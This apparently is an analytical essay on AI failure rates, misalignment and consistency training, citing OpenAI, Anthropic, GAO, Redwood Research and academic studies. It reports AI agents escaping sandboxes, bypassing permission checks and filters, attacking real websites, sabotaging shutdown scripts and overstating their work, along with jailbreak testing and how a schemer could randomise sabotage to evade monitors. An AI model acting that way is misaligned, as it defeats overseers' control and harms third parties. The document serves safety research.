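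In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI uses internally. The model instead followed the competition's rules, which called for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, blocked the submission at first. The model spent an hour finding a way out and then submitted its work.

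Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, though they seem to have attempted the same submission, so the difference may be less in which instruction they followed than in how long they kept trying. A model that works for an hour may have hundreds of chances to get past an obstacle, far more than one that stops as soon as it is blocked. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other competitors had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

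In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When an automated check blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the check. It openly described the purpose of these steps in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that every step can look acceptable by itself while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. A safeguard that reviews one action at a time can therefore approve every step of a run that breaks a rule.

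OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. OpenAI says the model then stayed aligned for longer. This supports the idea that instructions lose influence as a run continues, although OpenAI published no figures and made several changes at once.

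A new monitoring system reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. The low rating may be right for what happened, but the same command could have been more serious on another run.

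The replays didn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, partly because of randomness, so a small set of them gives only a rough idea of how much the monitor would catch. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. We don't know how many runs this covered, so we can't use the 3/n rule to put an upper bound on the failure rate.

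### Rates from Anthropic's monitoring

In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that during internal use the model in rare cases worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched subagents (additional AI agents that handle part of a task) with permission checks switched off. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

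The April card for Mythos Preview gives similar upper limits, according to the summary *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. Circumventing restrictions and giving subagents extra permissions each occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The rates for clear dishonesty and unauthorised data transfers were each below 0.0002%, or one in 500,000. Since all these figures are upper limits, they don't show whether the newer model was more reliable.

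These rates are per completion, which is normally one output from the model rather than a whole agent run. If each run contains 200 completions and 0.01% of completions are unwanted actions, then by the union bound at most 2% of runs contain at least one unwanted action. At a rate of 0.0002%, the limit is 0.04% of runs. The true share would be lower if several unwanted actions tended to occur in the same run. The system-card success rates for prompt injection are not comparable because they measure failures that attackers caused deliberately.

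These rates also include only what the monitoring detected. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic found no cases of long-term strategic deception in internal use, but such cases would be harder to find in a model that is good at avoiding detection.

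Tests before release can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, measurements of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer. That uncertainty makes monitoring of real use more valuable, even when its rates are incomplete.

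A failure rate can also mislead when it is calculated over a very large number of transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for serious incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

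These incidents are extremely rare among 481 million transcripts, but presumably very few of those transcripts involved a security exercise with an accidental internet connection. To estimate how likely the models were to attack in that situation, we would need to know how many runs had the faulty setup. The four runs by Opus 4.7 suggest that its behaviour there was more than a one-time accident.

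Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, so the misleading instructions can't fully explain what it did.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases from October. In one category, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in another it accessed data that a site had restricted or charged for. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact, and withheld some details to protect the organisations involved.

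Companies that report on their own systems choose what to monitor, what to publish and how to grade severity, and they have commercial reasons to present the results favourably. A company that looks carefully for failures and publishes them may also appear less safe than one that does neither, so the number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare developers.

### Government tests of four chatbots

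In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan attacks. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the requests triggered safeguards, such as refusals, on every platform, but that each one later produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. This took less than 12 hours per platform. The results became public on November 18, when Gliha and Freeman (2026) covered them in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

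GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about an explosive device and two others to a scenario about the electrical grid. It tested each platform once and identified the platforms only by letter in the results. Readers therefore can't use the results to rank the companies or tell how a platform would have done in the other scenario.

Four successes in four tests still leave the success rate uncertain, by the same reasoning as for a test with no failures. If the four tests were independent and had the same success rate r, the chance of four successes would be r^4. This falls to 5% at r = 47%, so the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 47%. For any one platform, with one success in one test, the lower bound is only 5%.

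These rates would describe a sustained effort by investigators, not a single request. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and then adapted to the replies. They planned to stop once a platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. A safety test that used only the prewritten prompts would have given every platform a perfect score. Because the investigators changed what they asked, the results don't show how much of the later compliance was due to chance, phrasing or the preceding conversation.

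GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. For reasons of safety and time, it didn't verify every step, as Brinsa points out, and it didn't build a device or attempt an attack. We also can't tell how much of a plan someone could have found without a chatbot just because the plan was viable. The companies have changed their products since the spring, so a new test might give different results.

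Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses in connection with the tests and concluded that three fell short of its current policy. That is a per-response failure rate of 0.9%, but GAO judged that ChatGPT had provided viable information overall. Both assessments could be correct if many acceptable answers together formed a plan, much as acceptable steps together produced a forbidden outcome in OpenAI's long-running agent. The three responses may also have contained most of the dangerous information, or OpenAI may have applied a more lenient standard than GAO. Outsiders would need the full conversations to tell, and GAO has good reason not to publish them.

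## Is occasional failure a separate problem from misalignment?

OpenAI's long-running agent spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish its work. The incident may have been rare, but an hour of effort towards one end doesn't look like a random slip. *Misalignment* usually means that an AI system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. A model that breaks a rule once in a hundred runs may have such a goal but rarely act on it, or it may be unreliable. Comparing several attempts removes many random errors, but a model with an unintended goal might look for a way round the comparison, and training it to be more consistent could make its behaviour worse.

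### The case for two kinds of failure

*The Hot Mess of AI*, which researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and elsewhere released in January 2026, tries to measure how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. Let X be the result of one run, t the intended result and m the average result over many runs. Then

average of (X − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (X − m)².

The left side is the error. On the right, (m − t)² is the squared *bias*, and the average of (X − m)² is the *variance*. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias, while one whose readings scatter around the true weight has variance. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong result every time, and 1 if its results are right on average but individual results are wrong.

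The team tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs scored by automated tests, and questions such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The team sampled each question at least 30 times, which was enough for a stable overall score but not always for a stable score on a single question.

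Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took on the software repairs. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the team also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half had about the same accuracy as the shorter half but clearly higher error-incoherence. In an example chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every sample.

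Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Agents can rarely use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. The team also trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which the team interprets as learning the right target before learning to reach it reliably.

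*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The blog version gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The post also warns about bad goals that developers train into a model by mistake, and argues for relatively more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

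### Why a 1% failure is 99% incoherent

Suppose a run either breaks a rule (X = 1) or doesn't (X = 0), and the failure probability is p. The target is 0 and the average result is p, so

squared bias = p²,

variance = p(1 − p),

error = p² + p(1 − p) = p,

error-incoherence = p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p.

By definition, a model that fails 1% of the time scores 99%, whatever causes the failures. A model that deliberately sabotaged one run in a hundred, chosen at random, would get the same score as one that made an innocent mistake equally often.

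The versions of the formula in the paper behave in much the same way. For the software repairs, the team averages squared errors over the automated tests, which gives exactly 1 − p for each test. The Brier score, a squared error for multiple-choice answers, gives 1 − p with two options and at least that much with more. The main multiple-choice results use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the logarithms of probabilities and is more extreme. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that if a model's usual answer is correct, this version counts practically all of the error as variance, however rare the mistakes are. With two options and one chosen answer per run, the scores are:

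| Failure probability | Error-incoherence, squared error | Error-incoherence, Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

The result doesn't hold for tests where a model gives a probability for every option, as the frontier models did on the science questions in the paper's main figures. A model that puts 1% on the wrong answer every time has a small error but no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The team found similar trends in both formats.

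Error-incoherence distinguishes occasional from systematic failure. In the opening section, model A always failed on the same ten prompts out of 100, and model B had a 10% chance of failing on each. A scores 0% and B scores 90%. But a high score doesn't rule out misalignment as a cause, because the score describes how a model's failures repeat, not why they happen.

Recording the kind of failure hardly helps. Suppose two agents each fail in 1% of runs. When the first fails, it always copies its own files to an outside server. The second makes ten unrelated mistakes equally often. If each kind of failure has its own category, the Brier version gives 99% for the first agent and 99.45% for the second. Most investigators would find the repeated copying far more alarming, but the two scores differ by less than half a percentage point.

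### Longer reasoning and larger models

The 1 − p rule can't explain why error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning, because models make more mistakes on the questions that take longer, and a higher p by itself would lower the score. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the extra scatter would come from the questions and would reveal little about the models. Splitting each question's samples at the median reasoning length doesn't rule this out. Whatever its source, the scatter still matters to anyone who gives a model long tasks.

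The evidence on model size is weaker. For models that choose a single answer, the Kullback–Leibler score over a set of questions is roughly

number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer / number of wrong answers.

A question that a small model always gets wrong adds to the bottom of this fraction but not the top. If a larger model always gets that question right, the question adds to neither, so the fraction can rise even if the larger model changes its answers less often. For example, a small model might get 40% of answers wrong, half of them on questions it always misses and half through lapses on questions it usually gets right. A large model might get 5% wrong, four-fifths of them through lapses. The fraction, error-incoherence, is then 50% for the small model and 80% for the large one, but lapses fall from 20% of answers to 4%.

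Graham and colleagues reanalysed the team's data with four other measures, including the rate of occasional errors. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three open model families. Occasional errors were therefore rarer in the largest models, even where they made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

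In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, RobertM (2026) argues that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments on model size. RobertM also objects that the very small models in one experiment were biased because they lacked ability, not because they tended to pursue something else. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the effect of size is complex and that the experiments show only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. He considers the link between incoherence and task length extremely robust.

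### Rare failures with a regular cause

Error-incoherence also combines failures that need different remedies. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because an early instruction has lost its influence, repeating the instruction may help. If it never looked inside the folder, a required check may help. Neither remedy would help much if training had left the agent too willing to delete things.

In the comments on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a member of the Hot Mess team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise one. This narrower term doesn't cover whether errors within a single run resemble each other, which matters a good deal in a long conversation.

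Some failures may look random only because nobody has noticed what triggers them. Suppose a model breaks a rule whenever a message contains a certain phrase and never otherwise, and the phrase appears in 1% of messages. Across all messages, the failure rate is 1% and error-incoherence is 99%. Among messages with the phrase, the failure rate is 100% and error-incoherence is 0. In general, if p_c is the failure probability in context c, then

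total variance = average of p_c(1 − p_c) + variance of p_c between contexts.

The average of p_c(1 − p_c) measures the variation that remains when the context is fixed, and in this example it is zero. The scores in *The Hot Mess of AI* don't separate this variation from variation between contexts. On the knowledge questions, the 30 samples consisted of three from each of ten prompts with different worked examples, so an error that one set of examples reliably caused would count as variance.

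Graham and colleagues used a measure based on entropy to separate random variation from variation linked to irrelevant cues. They asked 29 models 20 short questions in three versions, one neutral and two with an irrelevant cue, such as the offer of a tip or a threat, and collected 20 answers to each version. Wherever the answers varied appreciably, the variation within a version was several times larger than the variation linked to the cue. This suggests that much of the inconsistency was random, although the researchers could test only the cues they thought of. The result is also more informative about specially trained models than about ordinary ones, since every frontier model kept to one position on at least 17 of the 20 questions.

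A failure caused by an unclear instruction can also look like misalignment or chance. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work, even though they had been told to allow the shutdown. In later tests, the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The models had probably resolved the conflict between finishing the task and allowing the shutdown differently on different runs.

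A model can be misaligned and inconsistent at the same time. Earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in many unrelated areas. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 this way and asked it 175 questions that left little room for ambiguity or indifference. Its answers varied about as much as if it held 2.4 incompatible positions per question, compared with 1.06 for ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models. In 20 attempts to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. The training had plainly made the model worse, but it is hard to see a single stable goal behind its answers.

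### Could a hidden goal look random?

RobertM objected that the paper assumes there won't be deceptive schemers, models that hide a goal and appear friendly during testing. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody intended. A commenter who defended the paper added that a capable model with a fixed goal would normally take the best action available, and would randomise only if that served the goal at least as well.

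Randomising would sometimes serve a goal better than acting consistently. Another commenter pointed out that skilled players of many games randomise on purpose, and their choices would count as noise under error-incoherence. An overseer who can inspect only a few randomly chosen runs would soon catch a model that sabotaged every run, but might take a long time to catch one that sabotaged a random 1%. A schemer that waited for one particular opportunity would behave consistently when that opportunity arose, as Sohl-Dickstein expects, but a test would have to reproduce the opportunity to reveal the bias. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception in its own use of Mythos 5.1, so these cases remain hypothetical.

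Sohl-Dickstein also argues that high variance with very little bias would be a much better situation, because an unintended goal would then vary between copies of a model and over time. This is a real advantage if the failures have different results. But failures can all have the same result even when the score is high, as with the agent that copies its files, which scores 99%.

### Different failures with one direction

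*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. One agent, asked to convert a program to a new design, wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and the agent called its work an "additive approach". Another agent ran a setup script that reported errors, then told the researcher that the task was done. A third merged several solutions without mentioning that one of them cheated, but said so immediately when asked.

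These failures take different forms, and many happen only some of the time, but each makes the work look better than it is. Redwood Research calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking and suggests that it comes mainly from training on tasks that are hard to grade, where work that merely looks good can earn a reward. Redwood attributes the behaviour to a mixture of drives and habits, and doubts that the models have a coherent misaligned goal or intend sabotage. If this is right, the failures are not random, even though the models do not plan them.

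Error-incoherence can miss a shared direction of this kind. Suppose an agent's report scores +1 if it overstates the work, 0 if it is accurate and −1 if it understates the work. An agent that overstates 30% of the time and never understates has an average score of 0.3. Its squared bias is 0.09, which is 30% of its total error of 0.3, so its error-incoherence is the remaining 70%, even though every mistake is an overstatement.

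The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Hot Mess team expects bias to dominate when developers train a model towards the wrong objective, and believes this problem did not meaningfully affect its own tasks. Those tasks mostly had known answers or automated tests, whereas Redwood saw the most trouble on work that was hard to check.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, similarly objects that a measure requiring known answers can't detect when a model's outputs drift steadily away from reality in open-ended use. Kinne, who founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, presents it as a third kind of failure. But the drift would count as bias if someone could supply the right answers, so the gap is in what the tests cover.

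Redwood's evidence is informal. The researcher worked on unusually difficult tasks, often couldn't tell misalignment from lack of ability, and described some of the explanations as guesses. Both models now have successors. In the post, the researcher gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar behaviour to persist on tasks that are very difficult to check.

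### Separating the two in practice

Suppose an agent deletes its test logs in one of 100 runs. A tester can return to the state just before the deletion and sample the next step many times. If the agent deletes the logs in 90% of those samples, the failure is systematic in that context, and the overall rate of 1% mostly reflects how rarely the context arises.

To find the cue that triggers the failure, the tester changes one feature at a time, such as whether a test has just failed or whether the logs record a mistake by the agent. If removing the cue cuts the failure rate from 90% to nearly zero, ten samples of each version are enough to reveal it.

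The tester should also look at what failures on different tasks have in common. For false reports, this means giving the agent equal numbers of tasks it will finish and tasks it can't. An agent that misreported its work at random would call finished work unfinished about as often as the reverse. If 18 of 20 false reports overstated the work, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce at least 18 only about once in 5,000 tries.

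Failures in the same direction don't prove that the agent has an aim, because a habit of writing cheerful summaries would also produce overstatements. If an agent deletes logs to hide its mistakes, it should do so less often when deletion would hide nothing. A tester can check this by comparing runs where the agent knows there is a second copy it can't reach with runs where it knows there is only one. If the deletions stop when there is a second copy and resume when there isn't, the agent is probably deleting the logs to hide something. If the rate stays the same, a habit or a random error is more likely. Both versions need to look equally like real work, because a model that recognises one as a test may leave the logs alone just because it is being tested.

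## Can a model be trained to behave the same way every time?

Some models refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly but comply when the user puts it in a story. These models can already refuse, so their developers only need to train them to do it in both cases. *Consistency training* uses the model's own response to a plain prompt as the target for its response to an altered version of that prompt. In October 2025, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two forms of this training against jailbreaks and against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

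### Copying the answer

The simpler form works on the model's output. Suppose the plain prompt is a multiple-choice question, and the altered prompt adds that the user likes answer A, which is wrong. The researchers record the model's reply y to the plain prompt, then train the model to give the same reply to the altered one, by minimising

−log P(y | altered prompt),

where P is the model's probability of giving that reply. The original model writes all the target replies before training starts.

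On average, this loss is lowest when the altered prompt produces the same distribution of replies as the plain one. If a model complies with a plain request 2% of the time and with the jailbroken version 60% of the time, perfect training would lower the 60% to 2%, but not below. So the method trains a model to treat the two prompts alike, but not to answer either one the same way every time.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model had refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one, so every response the model was trained to give was a refusal.

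### Matching the internal state

The other form works on the model's activations. Let h(t, l) be the activations at token t and layer l when the model reads the altered prompt, and h₀(t, l) the original model's activations when it reads the plain prompt. The loss is

average over t and l of ‖h(t, l) − h₀(t, l)‖²,

the squared distance between the two states. The target h₀ stays fixed, so the model can lower the loss only by changing how it processes the altered prompt. The two prompts differ in length, so the researchers compare only the stretch of identical tokens at the end of both. Unlike activation capping, which adjusts one direction while a model runs, this method changes the model's parameters and acts on every direction at once.

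Before any training, the researchers checked whether matching the states would help. They took the small model Gemma 2 2B and overwrote its activations on altered prompts with those from the plain prompts. The share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. Training achieved less than half of that gain, as the first row shows:

| Model | Avoids the user's wrong answer, before | After output training | After activation training |
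|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two forms did about equally well on sycophancy, and accuracy on the same questions without the user's opinion changed by at most 2.5 points. Their jailbreak results were very different. The next table shows how many jailbroken requests from a collection called ClearHarm succeeded, and how many harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks the models answered.

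| Model | Jailbreaks that succeed: before | Output | Activation | Harmless requests answered: before | Output | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% | 98.1% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100% |
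| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Output training almost eliminated these jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless requests. Every jailbreak example in its training had ended in a refusal, so it may have learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training would correct this, but they didn't try it. The test used only 105 harmless requests, all chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would see a lower refusal rate.

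Activation training caused fewer wrongful refusals on this test, but most jailbreaks still worked on the three newer models. Combining activation and output training on Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than output training alone.

The paper does not report sampling the same prompt more than once. Its results show that the average failure rate fell, but not whether the remaining failures came from prompts that fail every time or only some of the time.

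### Fresh answers and old ones

Developers could instead train on a fixed collection of good replies. Irpan and colleagues give two reasons why such a collection becomes outdated. If the company changes its rules about what to refuse, the replies will still follow the old ones. And if an older model wrote the replies, training on them can make a newer model less capable. Consistency training should avoid both problems because the current model writes its own training targets.

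The evidence on how training affects capability is mixed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist sycophancy, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was a much weaker model, so another training method could easily do better than this.

In the jailbreak experiments, the old replies came from the previous model in the same family. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 87.5% of the harmless requests after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's replies, compared with 73.1% after training on its own. However, more jailbreaks succeeded after training on the old replies (11.2%) than after training on its own (2.9%). On Gemma 3 4B, training on the old replies reduced successful jailbreaks to 3.9%, while training on the model's own replies reduced them only to 33.7%.

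The more dependable advantage is that nobody has to rewrite the targets when the rules change. People still have to choose the plain prompts, decide how to alter them, and remove cases where the model replied badly to the plain prompt.

### Twenty rejections in a row

Those experiments all use pairs of single prompts, as does most of the later work. One exception is a test in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) in which a user repeatedly rejects the model's answer. The paper also extends consistency training to the attention weights and to the hidden values of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

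In the rejection test, Gemma 3 27B answers a question, and the user rejects the answer without giving a reason, using a neutral message such as "I don't think that's right, try again". Gemma models tend to respond with increasingly distressed language. A judge model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores of 5 or more as high. They also told the model about a command that would delete it, and recorded how often it used the command within 20 turns.

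| Training | High distress at turn 20: everyday requests | Puzzles | Used the delete command: everyday requests | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% | 42% | 47% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% | 18% | 9% |
| Output consistency | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Activation consistency | 89.6% | 86.7% | 45% | 39% |
| Attention consistency | 84.8% | 90.7% | 37% | 43% |
| Feed-forward consistency | 88.8% | 94.7% | 32% | 36% |

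For output training, the researchers collected 1,868 moments when the original model had become distressed. Each altered prompt was the conversation up to that point, and the target was the calm reply the model gave when asked the question alone, which another model sometimes edited for tone. This training eliminated high distress at turn 20.

The three internal methods mostly made distress worse. Gautam and colleagues report that these methods also matched or exceeded the original model's use of the delete command, but their table shows lower rates in five of six cases. They think the methods failed because the plain prompt contains only the question, so there is no calm state for the model to match for the later replies and rejections.

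Internal methods have a similar problem with prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so its activations on the question are the same with or without the attacker's words. The loss that compares these activations is therefore already zero, and training on it doesn't change the model. But output training eliminated the extra compliance these attacks caused, which had been 52 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 36 on Gemma 3 27B.

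Output training also worked on the other two new problems. In one, models had learned to misbehave when given a particular system prompt. In the other, models adopt the character of someone like Hitler after reading a series of harmless biographical facts. After training on examples about Hitler alone, the model stopped adopting any of the 44 characters in the test.

The rejection test covers long conversations, but only a narrow kind. It used one model, 40 questions and 200 conversations per method. The rejections contained no information, so the model was right to ignore them. The test measured distress, not the quality of the answers, so a model that repeated its first answer 20 times would have passed.

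The effect on safety is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. According to the main text, training on these conversations raised the success rate of harmful ClearHarm requests from 49% to 87%, which would be a serious loss of safety. According to the appendix, the refusal rate rose from 49% to 87%, which would be a large gain.

The same training had opposite effects in a further test with five harmful characters. When the biographical facts came before the question, the model's score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 on a 100-point scale of how well its answers reflected human values. When the facts came after the question, the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to cooperate calmly, including with instructions to play a role.

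### Consistency as a general goal

In August 2026, Pres, Li and colleagues argued in *Position* that developers should train for consistency in general instead of treating each failure separately. Ordinary training scores each reply by itself, but some faults appear only when we compare replies. If a model tells one user that a policy is wise and another that it is foolish, each answer may look reasonable until we notice that it matches what that user already believed.

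Pres and colleagues propose a function φ that compares the replies to two or more related prompts. It equals 0 if the replies are consistent and −1 if they are not. Developers would then maximise

usual training objective + λ × average of φ,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Being consistent doesn't always mean giving the same answer. A model that learns a new fact should change its answers to all the questions that depend on it. The rule can also cover what a model says about itself, so that a model that claims to get 70% of maths questions right actually does.

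The usual objective has to stay in the formula because consistency alone favours whatever the model already does most often. Suppose a model complies with a request with probability p, and φ is −1 whenever two independent replies disagree. They disagree with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both 0 and 1. Training that only reduced disagreement would push a model that complies 40% of the time towards never complying, and one that complies 60% of the time towards always complying.

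Pres and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving only cautious, useless answers. They recommend training for helpfulness as well as consistency, and they don't want models to be perfectly consistent. Their proposal could in principle cover replies at different turns of a conversation, but training would be harder because changing one reply also changes the prompts that follow.

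### Making a bad habit stronger

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether consistency training can strengthen a fault that a model already has. They started with 108 open models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some cheated on tests to earn a high score (reward hacking), and some agreed with users' wrong answers. Others relied on misleading cues when rating restaurant reviews, or had emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice leads to broader misbehaviour.

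They applied seven methods, including Irpan and colleagues' output training and activation training. In the other five, the model writes one or more answers, then selects, scores or revises them, and trains on the result. For each fault, the table gives the share of runs across all seven methods in which the fault became less common, and the average change for output training and activation training.

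| Fault | Runs that reduced it | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Misleading cues | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The results varied so much that the standard deviation between runs was often larger than the average effect. Output training raised sycophancy by 10 points on average but lowered it in seven of 20 runs. A developer who tried it once could easily have concluded that it worked. (Africa and Mani give the total as 602 runs, although their counts for the four faults add up to 682.)

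One possible explanation is selection. If a method keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, and high-scoring answers are more often bad, training on the kept answers will make the fault worse. Africa and Mani prove this, but in their data selection seems to explain little of the overall pattern. In most cases, the share of bad answers differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. In a reward-hacking experiment, training on a single answer worked about as well as choosing the best of several.

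They therefore attribute most of the change to the training data as a whole. The answers a model produces during these procedures differ from its usual ones, and training on them shifts its behaviour even when no answers are selected over others. As a check, they trained models on a single greedy answer to each prompt. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, less than with the best methods, while sycophancy hardly changed. A method that had the model revise its own draft raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, so selecting or revising answers probably does contribute to sycophancy.

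Africa and Mani also distinguish between brittle and coherent faults. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many ways, such as repeating a question to inflate a count or guessing the test cases, while the sycophantic models followed one template of agreement and praise. Consistency training can more easily reinforce a habit that stays the same when the prompt changes.

To support this, the researchers compared the training answers of a small model and a large one, and found that they differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But a comparison between two models doesn't directly show how stable one model's behavior is when its prompts change.

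Irpan and colleagues got the opposite result, with both methods reducing sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that Irpan's models mostly gave honest answers to plain prompts, whereas their own were already sycophantic and so produced bad targets. This may not be the whole explanation, because the plain prompt in Africa and Mani's example asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

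The danger may also be smaller for finished products. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama 3.1 base models, which had not learned to follow instructions, but had almost no effect on the instruction-trained versions. However, in a separate test of harmful requests, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only the fault they were trying to fix would have missed this.

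Africa and Mani didn't test models that hide a goal. They expect this fault to be coherent, and if it is, consistency training might strengthen it.

### When the answer should change

A developer who trains a model to ignore the difference between two prompts has to be sure that the difference doesn't matter, but in a conversation it often does. Suppose a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and the model refuses. The user then explains that they are taking a marketing course and studying how brands imitate celebrities' writing styles. A good model would now help with the legitimate part of the request.

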